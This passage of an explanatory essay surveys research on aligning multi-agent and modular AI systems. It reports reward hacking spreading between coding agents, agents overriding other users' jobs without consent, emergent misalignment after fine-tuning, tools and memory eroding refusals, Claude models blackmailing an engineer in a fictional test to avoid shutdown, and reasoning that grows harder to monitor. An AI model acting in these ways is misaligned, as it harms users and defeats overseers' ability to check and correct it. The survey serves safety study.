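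Engineers can instead check actions as they happen. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tests each message in a negotiation between agents against fixed rules, without trying to prove anything about every possible negotiation. Zhang and colleagues built a monitor that checks only the combinations of updates in use at the time. It had to check 20% to 34% of proposed actions, and at most 1.27% of the combinations still failed.

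Alignment also includes things that are hard to put in a contract. A program can check whether a message contains a labelled record more easily than whether a letter to a council gives a false impression. A contract also guarantees nothing when its assumptions fail, although a system is supposed to stay aligned even then. Contracts are therefore much better at preventing known kinds of harm than at giving a system good aims.

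### What happens in teams of AI agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that behaves well alone also behaves well in a team. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, an average of $1,080 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up for savings.

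Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coders that used the same Claude model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's, a difference of about 16 or 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about 5 for the two weakest. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. A developer therefore couldn't have predicted a team's behaviour from the model's capability or from its teams' results on another task.

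Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists use to explain why people often fail to help in an emergency when others are present. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, or to try to fix it if they did notice. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the average gap from 24 points to 4. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because the model that identified the behaviours in the transcripts had been given each program's results, and in the news task the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

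Group chats and reviews by other agents did not reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file. This is slightly awkward for supporters of modular design, because it works by letting one agent make changes across all the modules.

Those agents shared a goal, whereas *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that worked for different people and had to share a resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. It compared one agent serving everyone with a team in which each person had an agent and the agents could exchange messages. The table gives the results for two Claude models as a fraction of the best possible outcome.

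| Shared resource | Opus 5, single agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, single agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

When the number of agents sharing a computing budget rose from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents instead did too much, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so judging the group only by its total output would have rewarded agents for overriding other users' wishes.

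In a fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that completed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but the message had reached its working context in only 47% to 67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, agents honoured the request in 73% of reruns with the check, compared with 46% without it. The check works like a contract by ensuring that an assumption holds before the agent acts. Other settings needed different remedies, such as a lead agent to set priorities for the computing budget.

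Bad behaviour can also spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The rules required them to report the fault and forbade them to write code aimed at the test. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams that kept a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Rejecting the cheats only partly prevented this. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record still cheated.

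Google DeepMind saw something similar without planting a cheat. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), 100 of its agents were working on 71 open mathematics problems. They had correctly solved 37 when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the grader had accepted false solutions to the other 34.

Vaid's results are also the best evidence that the quality of the parts still matters. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on one problem but did not occur on another. A bad example is dangerous mainly to agents willing to follow it, so aligning individual agents is still worthwhile even though it isn't enough.

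All the agents in these experiments were general language models with limited assignments, so the results are only indirect evidence about narrow modules. A chess program can't learn to cheat by reading a teammate's code, but it also can't notice that the finished system harms patients or warn anyone about a faulty test. General models can watch for such problems, though teams of them sometimes fail to, and most narrow modules would lack the ability. Builders of a truly modular system would therefore have less reason to worry about bad behavior spreading between modules, but they would have to take full responsibility for the whole system themselves, probably through the integrator.

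### How a group differs from a single system

In 2020, Ngo compared one AGI with a group of AGIs able to do the same amount of intellectual work. Each member of his group was generally intelligent and might have large goals of its own, so his comparison applies better to teams of agents than to Drexler's services or to the modules inside one system.

Ngo thought that a group might be easier to understand, because its members would have to share information in some common language, and people could limit how much they shared. A commenter replied that agents under pressure to send less would compress their messages, and perfectly compressed messages look like random noise to anyone who doesn't know the code. Limiting message length may therefore not make the group easier to understand unless people also require readable language.

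Correcting a group may be harder. Developers can retrain a single system on a new objective, but if a group receives one score, they have to work out which members raised or lowered it. When 100 agents contribute equally and independently to a score, each accounts for only 1% of its variation. Ngo also described how an agent that starts to learn a useful skill may at first disrupt the others. The group's score then falls, and training discourages the agent from using the skill.

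A group can also reorganise itself more easily than a single trained network can, because its members can change their procedures without changing their weights. This could help them correct a mistake, but it also means the group may work differently a month after people test it.

Ngo expected a group to pursue goals less single-mindedly than one equally intelligent system, because its members might work towards different ends. But competition between them could also lead the whole group to behave dangerously, he thought, much as competition between companies can make chimpanzees less safe from humans. He thought the members' training would matter most, and that with the same training it was unclear whether a group or a single system would be preferable. One critic doubted that weaker goals would make an AGI safer, because perhaps only a few designs are both safe and feasible.

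The line between a group and a single system isn't always clear. Another commenter suggested a thought experiment in which someone cuts every cable between two sets of computers. If both sides keep pursuing goals, there were at least two agents. The forecaster in the warehouse example would just wait for questions if it were cut off, so by this test it and the planner are parts of one agent. Retraining the planner might then be enough to change what the system pursues, whereas changing one member of a group of agents leaves the others' goals unchanged.

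### Four layers of safeguards

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection for networks of agents. The table's last column shows how each layer applies to the clinic's leak.

| Layer | Main measures | Possible effect on the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Controlled environments, access rights, taxes on harm, reputations, automatic pauses | A gateway keeps the records agent from passing data straight to the messaging agent |
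| Safety of each agent | Alignment, resistance to manipulation, reliable ways to stop it | The messaging agent refuses a suspicious request |
| Monitoring and oversight | Live tracking, independent human overseers, deliberate attacks to find weaknesses | An overseer notices private data leaving and stops it |
| Regulation | Legal liability, standards, insurance, limits on concentrated power | The clinic has to pay for the harm, so it has a reason to prevent it |

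The design is sensible because it doesn't rely on any one measure. If each layer independently stops 90% of failures, only one in 10,000 gets through all four. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that the layers have to fail in largely different ways for this to work. Yet they suggest AI judges to decide whether agents have fulfilled their contracts, AI overseers to decide whether an agent was negligent, and AI attackers to find weaknesses. If these are all versions of one model, they may miss the same failures, and in the worst case one failure in ten would still get through.

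Human checks are more obviously limited, because they require so many people. If 10,000 agents each take one important action an hour, and a person needs a minute to check it, the market needs about 167 people checking at all times. Tomašev and colleagues concede that a highly capable network might also overwhelm or manipulate its human overseers. They want the market to operate apart from the open internet, but much of an agent's value comes from what it can do in the outside world, and every channel that lets it act there also gives something harmful a way out.

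### Could markets and reputation align a collective?

Markets work best on harms that people can measure and trace to somebody. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a shared database in which agents store information. An agent that fills it with near-copies makes searching slower and less accurate for everyone else, so the market could charge a high fee for text that is 95% redundant and a low one for new, verifiable information. A market might also have helped the agents that shared a computing budget, because bids could have shown which jobs were most urgent. But that would favour users with more money, which the group's members may not want.

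Serious harm is harder to price. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents deposit a stake before high-risk work and lose it if an overseer finds that they acted maliciously or negligently. Suppose a harmful act brings a gain of g, overseers detect it with probability p, and the agent then loses a stake of S. The stake deters an agent that cares only about expected profit if

p × S > g

To deter an act that would gain an agent $1,000, the stake has to be above $2,000 if overseers detect half of such acts, above $20,000 if they detect 5%, and above $1 million if they detect one in 1,000. Stakes that large would keep most honest agents out of the market. So the method depends on good detection, but people lack it when a harm comes from an unfamiliar combination of parts.

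It may also be unclear who should pay for any harm. In the clinic, for example, both modules met their specifications. Tomašev and colleagues point to company law, under which a firm can be held liable without dividing the blame among its employees. That approach would work well for a team of agents with one owner, but it would be much harder to apply to agents from thirty companies that worked together for an hour and then separated.

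Reputation has similar difficulties. It is based on past behaviour, so it is most informative about common, visible faults and least informative about rare disasters. An agent could behave well on small jobs for a year, then misuse the trust this earned when given a large one. If the same model works under many names, people would also have to combine its records, because a failure by one copy is evidence about the rest. Tomašev and colleagues want to tie each agent's identity to a legal owner, which would help punish fraud but wouldn't show which agents share a model.

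Vaid's experiments were a small test of whether AI agents learn from another agent's punishment. After another agent's cheat was accepted, some agents also read that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. Copying fell from 96% to 68%, a real improvement, though most of the agents still cheated. The experiments didn't fully test reputation, because the agents had no stake of their own and no future business to lose. An AI agent may not mind losing either, but its owner will, so reputation may work mainly by giving companies a reason to choose better agents.

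Companies will respond in that way only if customers can tell which agents are better. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge the danger of adverse selection, where careful agents cost more to run and lose customers to careless ones that look just as good. They propose safety certificates that allow careful agents to charge more. But a bad certificate could be worse than none. In Vaid's experiments, a faulty automatic check marked one agent's cheat as accepted, which made it an example for the other agents. A market that rated such work highly would both spread the cheating and pay for it.

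Agents can also undermine a market without breaking its written rules. Pricing programs have learned to keep prices high by watching one another, without any agreement. Agents might likewise learn to stay just below the level of activity that triggers an automatic pause, so Tomašev and colleagues want some of the limits to be secret and changeable. Somebody then has to run the market, set the secret limits and decide who may trade, and a powerful company or the network itself might take control of that role.

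The most dependable measures in the proposal are probably those that don't rely on incentives. A gateway between agents that can read private records and agents that can send messages works even if neither responds to money or reputation. But somebody has to recognise in advance that the two abilities are dangerous together, and each extra gateway makes the network slower and less useful. When nobody has foreseen a dangerous combination, the network still depends on an agent or a person who notices the harm and has the authority to stop it.

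## Whether alignment survives the addition of a new ability

All of these safeguards depend on knowing how the parts behave, and a system that gains one module after another keeps changing. Suppose engineers test an assistant thoroughly, find it honest and careful, and then make it better at writing software. The new ability may be harmless in itself, but the assistant may no longer be honest about other things.

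Whether alignment survives depends largely on how the engineers add the ability. They can retrain the model, which changes weights that its other abilities also use. They can keep those weights fixed and attach a new part, such as an adapter or an image processor. Or they can give the model a tool or a memory and change nothing else. If the weights stay fixed, the model responds as it did before when given exactly the same input, so some of the old test results still hold, but retraining removes the guarantee that any of them do.

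### Retraining shared weights

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on a single task, writing code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia, a regional site of the journal that published the work, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others contained violent advice. Betley and colleagues call this "emergent misalignment".

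*Emergent Misalignment*, an earlier version of the work by Betley and colleagues, reports that the effect disappeared when the training examples gave an innocent reason for the insecure code, such as a lesson on computer security. The flaws in the code were therefore not enough to cause the effect. One interpretation is that the model learned to be the kind of assistant that secretly harms its users, which would behave badly on any subject.

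*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead attributes the effect to the erosion of earlier alignment training. Erosion may contribute, but it doesn't explain why fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code meant for teaching, left the models' alignment largely intact.

The effect also occurs in newer models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared four model families, including Qwen3.5, and alignment scores fell in all four after training on insecure code.

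Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a way to teach a model the narrow task without causing broad misalignment. They varied the learning schedule, but found no strong case of a model that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned. They did find that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning partly predicted how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. In two small models, researchers at Anthropic have also found patterns of internal activity that correspond to traits such as "evil", and used them to identify training data that would strengthen a trait. If such methods work on larger models, developers could screen an addition before making it.

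*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a little further training on correct answers suppressed emergent misalignment, even when those answers came from a different subject. It warns that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to fix.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives a reason to doubt even this repair. Its researchers took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it further on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. On the standard questions, the rate of misaligned answers fell to about 0.1%. But when the model's instructions resembled those in the original coding data, a substantial share of its answers to two of the eight questions were still misaligned. The extra training had left the misalignment in place in the context where it began, and a developer who ran only the standard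 test would have missed it.

Harmless additions can also cause damage, which matters more because few developers would deliberately train a product on insecure code. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a popular set of ordinary instructions and answers, and the share of harmful requests it answered harmfully rose from about 5% to 32%. For a small Llama 2 chat model, the share rose from under 1% to 16%. This damage differs from emergent misalignment because the models became more willing to help with bad requests but did not start recommending the enslavement of humanity.

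Models that generate their own training tasks have the same problem. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models that had improved at programming by setting themselves coding tasks and solving them. All of the models became less safe, although the tasks contained nothing openly harmful. In the models tracked during training, safety declined gradually. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. An agent that had taught itself to use a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

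Inspecting the training data is therefore not enough. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an extreme case. Researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned with the insecure-code data and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing a number with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could become misaligned too. The effect seems to require that both models come from the same or very similar original models, which is common when a company uses its best model to write training data for a smaller specialist.

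### Merging models

Engineers can also combine abilities without any further training, by merging the weights of models that started out as copies of one base model. They subtract the base model's weights from each specialist's to find what its training changed, and then add the changes together:

merged model = base + λ₁ × (specialist 1 − base) + λ₂ × (specialist 2 − base) + …

Each λ controls how much of a specialist's change to include. With shared weights, adding these scaled changes together is about as close as one can get to building AGI by addition. In 2022, Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues showed that a change can also be usefully subtracted. They trained a copy of GPT-2 on toxic text and subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model, which reduced the share of toxic output from 4.8% to 0.8%.

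Each change contains everything the specialist model learned, not only its knowledge of its subject. In 2024, Hasan Hammoud and colleagues found that common merging methods passed on misalignment along with expertise, so one badly aligned specialist could make the merged model misaligned too. They got better results when they treated alignment as another skill to preserve, by including examples of safe behaviour when choosing how much of each model to use.

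Specialists that all pass their safety tests could still cause trouble together. Suppose a base model refuses dangerous requests with a margin of 10 points, where anything above zero means a refusal, and that training in a specialism costs 3 points. Each of four specialists still has a margin of 7. If engineers add all four changes in full and the effects simply add up, the margin becomes

10 − (4 × 3) = −2

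and the merged model complies. Averaging the changes would leave a margin of 7, but would also include only a quarter of each specialist's training. These figures are invented, and effects in real networks don't add up so neatly, but small losses that testers would tolerate in one specialist may be too large in a merger of many.

Merging can also restore safety. Rishabh Bhardwaj and colleagues (2024) calculated the difference in weights between a safe model and a version without its safeguards, then added that difference to models that fine-tuning had made less safe. Harmful answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% in models fine-tuned with adapters, and from 9.2% to 1.5% in models fine-tuned on all their weights. The models kept most of their new skills. So engineers can add back at least some alignment, though these tests measured refusals rather than what a model pursues over a long task.

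### Attaching a part to fixed weights

Keeping the original weights fixed does not guarantee that a model stays aligned. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, the researchers trained the two Qwen models with adapters, which left the original weights unchanged, but the models' alignment scores still fell. An adapter's output mixes with the model's own at many points inside the network, so the adapter can change the answer to any question while it is switched on.

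Engineers can remove an adapter and get exactly the original model back. They can also compare the two versions on the same questions, which makes it easy to tell whether the adapter caused a fault. After retraining, they can do either only if the company kept the old model, and going back to it would lose everything else the new one had learned.

Vision is the best-studied example of adding a new ability to an aligned language model. Engineers usually take an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and train a small network to connect it to the language model. They often retrain the language model too, so many of these systems both add a module and change shared weights.

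When Qi and colleagues built a vision model from the Llama 2 chat model, the rate of harmful responses rose from zero to about 19%. In 2024, Yongshuo Zong and colleagues found similar declines in safety in several vision models. They blamed these partly on harmful examples in the training data and partly on forgetting of earlier safety training. Training on a dataset based on about 2,000 images restored much of the safety, with little loss of usefulness.

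Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because some remedies work without retraining the model. Yunhao Gou and colleagues (2024) had models check their own answers. When an answer seemed unsafe, the researchers replaced the picture with a written description and asked again. The models then refused far more often. Qin Liu and colleagues (2024) found that adding a picture shifted the language model's internal activity away from the patterns it had learned to handle safely in text. Shifting it back cut one model's rate of unsafe responses from 61.5% to as low as 3.2%. The model had apparently kept its ability to recognise a dangerous request, but did not reliably use it when the request included a picture.

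A core model can be unchanged and well aligned on all its earlier inputs, and still fail because a new module sends it information in an unfamiliar form. This might also happen with sound, readings from a robot's sensors or messages from a specialist model.

### Adding tools and memory

Adding a tool or a memory changes only what a model reads and what it can do. Shao and colleagues tested how much these changes alone could weaken an agent's safety, using leading models from 2025.

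In one experiment, a coding agent worked through software problems for three rounds and stored summaries of the strategies that had succeeded. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% beforehand to 54.4% with the summaries available. The summaries came from ordinary software repair, and the model's weights stayed the same. The rate at which it successfully produced harmful code rose by less, from 0.6% to 20.6%.

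An agent can also learn the wrong goal from its memory. Shao and colleagues gave models records of past cases with the ratings each action had received, then a new case in which the best-rated action would be wrong. A medical agent whose records favoured reassurance told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Several leading models chose the highly rated but harmful action in more than 60% of the 40 cases, and none did so without the records. The researchers wrote the records by hand to create this conflict, so the result shows a weakness but not how often it would cause trouble in practice.

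In a longer simulation, where the memory built up by itself, a customer-service agent behaved well for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, got a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. By round 60 its safety had fallen sharply. A test at round 50 would have found nothing wrong, though the simulation used only ten questions to measure the agent's behaviour at each stage.

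Tools led to different failures. Agents made a tool for one job and later reused it where security mattered more. On average, they acted unsafely in 65.5% of 25 cases designed to expose such risks. In about half of the unsafe cases the tool had a flaw, and in the others the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. For example, one agent wrote a program to remove names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records. The program would have passed a test on customer records, but it left ages and postcodes in the medical records, and these can be enough to identify a patient.

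Agents were also poor at judging whether outside tools were safe. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects, and the best of six models rejected only 7.3% of them. Simply telling that model to assess each project's safety raised its rejection rate to 69%, so not checking caused much of the failure.

Even a change in procedure affected alignment. An automatic search for better ways to organise a coding agent produced a procedure that makes three attempts and combines them. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed attempt, which for a harmful request could be the most harmful one. The table shows the results for memory and procedure, and the effect of a short instruction meant to repair the damage.

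| Change and measure | Before | After | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: harmful code produced | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Procedure: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Procedure: harmful code produced | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The instructions reversed between about a fifth and three eighths of the damage. Unlike a change in weights, though, the addition is easy to remove. If engineers delete the stored summaries, the coding agent should go back to refusing nearly everything, but it would lose what it had learned.

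### Training across many domains

When companies train a model with reinforcement learning on one domain after another, the variety of domains might affect what the model learns to pursue, even if no single domain damages its alignment.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework describing which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in every environment, such as reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model works out what its grader will score highly and does that, whatever the task.

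A simplified example, separate from the framework's mathematics, shows why the variety of training tasks could matter. Suppose a model makes 100,000 training attempts, divided equally among different kinds of task. At first it uses a habit suited to the particular task in 10% of attempts and a general strategy in 0.1%. Both always succeed, and training strengthens each in proportion to how often it is rewarded.

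| Kinds of task | Rewards for each habit | Rewards for the general strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 |

Each habit earns rewards on only one kind of task, while the general strategy earns them on every kind. With more than 100 kinds of task, the general strategy gets more reinforcement than any single habit, although it began a hundred times rarer. *Physics of RL* describes an earlier toy model in which reward-seeking can likewise start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are varied enough.

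A model can do well in every domain by seeking reward, or by working out what the user wants and doing it. Training on varied tasks favours both strategies, and they earn the same reward where graders reward exactly what users want. But if graders reward something the user wouldn't want on 2% of tasks, a skilled reward-seeker can earn full reward on every task, while a loyal assistant can earn it on only 98%. A developer who adds a domain with a badly designed grader may therefore strengthen reward-seeking, which would affect the model's behaviour in every other domain.

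Reward-seeking can be hard to detect. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward by doing something its designers did not intend. A reward-seeking model might consider faking the result of a software test, decide that a grader would probably notice, and write honest code instead. It behaves as intended but for the wrong reason, and might act differently if it thought nobody was checking.

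The evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo and OpenAI reported an experiment on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that another authority, such as its users, wanted something else. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways, including how they were trained, so the Olmo result doesn't refute the prediction. A direct test would train copies of one model with the same amount of compute, one on, say, 10 kinds of task and another on 1,000, and compare them.

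If the prediction holds, it favors building generality from narrow modules over adding domains to a single model, because a module trained on one kind of task gains little from a strategy that works on every kind.

### Alignment that carries over

A model's alignment can fail to keep up when the model gains a new ability. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of conversations without tools. That had been enough when people mainly used the models for chat, but it didn't prepare them to act by themselves with access to email. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this gap was largely responsible for the blackmail.

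The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on transcripts in which it resisted temptation in thousands of situations like those used to test it. Its average rate of misconduct on three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and with a larger training set to about 1%. But this training mostly improved the model's behaviour in situations like the tests, and did not reduce misconduct in separate, broader audits.

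A less direct method worked better. Kutasov and colleagues wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The model has no tools in these conversations and no temptation of its own. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well on the three tests as training on 85 million tokens of situations resembling the tests, and the resulting model did better in the audits. The result depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the misconduct rate was 19%.

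Training on other distant material (documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs) cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, and the benefits persisted through later reinforcement learning on safety tasks. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety conversations also helped, even though the model never needed to use the tools. This is an easy precaution for anyone about to give a model new tools.

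These results are encouraging, but most come from older and smaller Claude models and a limited set of tests. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating.

OpenAI found evidence of similar transfer. It used reinforcement learning to strengthen traits such as honesty and openness to correction in realistic conversations about health, law, science and other subjects. The model then did better than a comparison model on more than 80% of over 50 separate tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on a small open model from OpenAI, but their results on other models were much weaker. They suspected that their training data was not good enough to improve those models, and that newer models had less room for improvement.

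Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic on understanding the insides of its models, is more pessimistic in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, in which a few of the many kinds of training compared carried over unusually well. But it means developers shouldn't expect a model's good behaviour to carry over automatically to a new ability.

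Emergent misalignment spreads unevenly, and after repair it survived only in certain contexts. Training in either good or bad behaviour seems to carry over best when it changes how the model understands its role, as the advice conversations probably did, and worst when it teaches only what to do in one situation.

### What to test again

How much testing an addition requires depends on which old results it leaves intact.

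| Addition | Old results that still hold | What needs testing |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained or merged weights | None for certain | Everything, including unrelated subjects |
| Adapter on fixed weights | Those with the adapter switched off | Everything with it switched on, alone and with other adapters |
| New sense on fixed weights | Those for inputs without the new sense | Old dangerous requests in the new form |
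| Tool | Those for tasks where the tool is absent | Choice and use of the tool, including in other domains |
| Memory | Those with the memory empty | Behaviour at intervals as the memory fills |

The tests should include contexts that resemble the new training, since a fault may persist there after it has disappeared everywhere else. Repeating the usual questions in ordinary conversation would not reveal a fault that appears only when the instructions mention code. More answers do help to find faults that are merely rare. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* used eight questions and 30 answers to each, for a total of 240. With that many answers, the chance of seeing at least one case of misbehavior is about 91% if the model misbehaves in 1% of answers, but only 21% if it does so in 0.1%. Thousands more answers would catch the rarer fault.

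Developers also have to keep some tests out of training. Once they train a model on situations like those in a test, a good score on that test is weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere, as the blackmail experiments showed.

A new ability can make alignment tests less reliable. Many of these tests depend on reading a model's written reasoning, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. A test that caught bad intentions last year may miss them now. Developers can check for this by running their tests on a model with a known fault, such as one trained on insecure code and then apparently repaired. If the tests miss the fault, passing them is very weak evidence that the new system is aligned.
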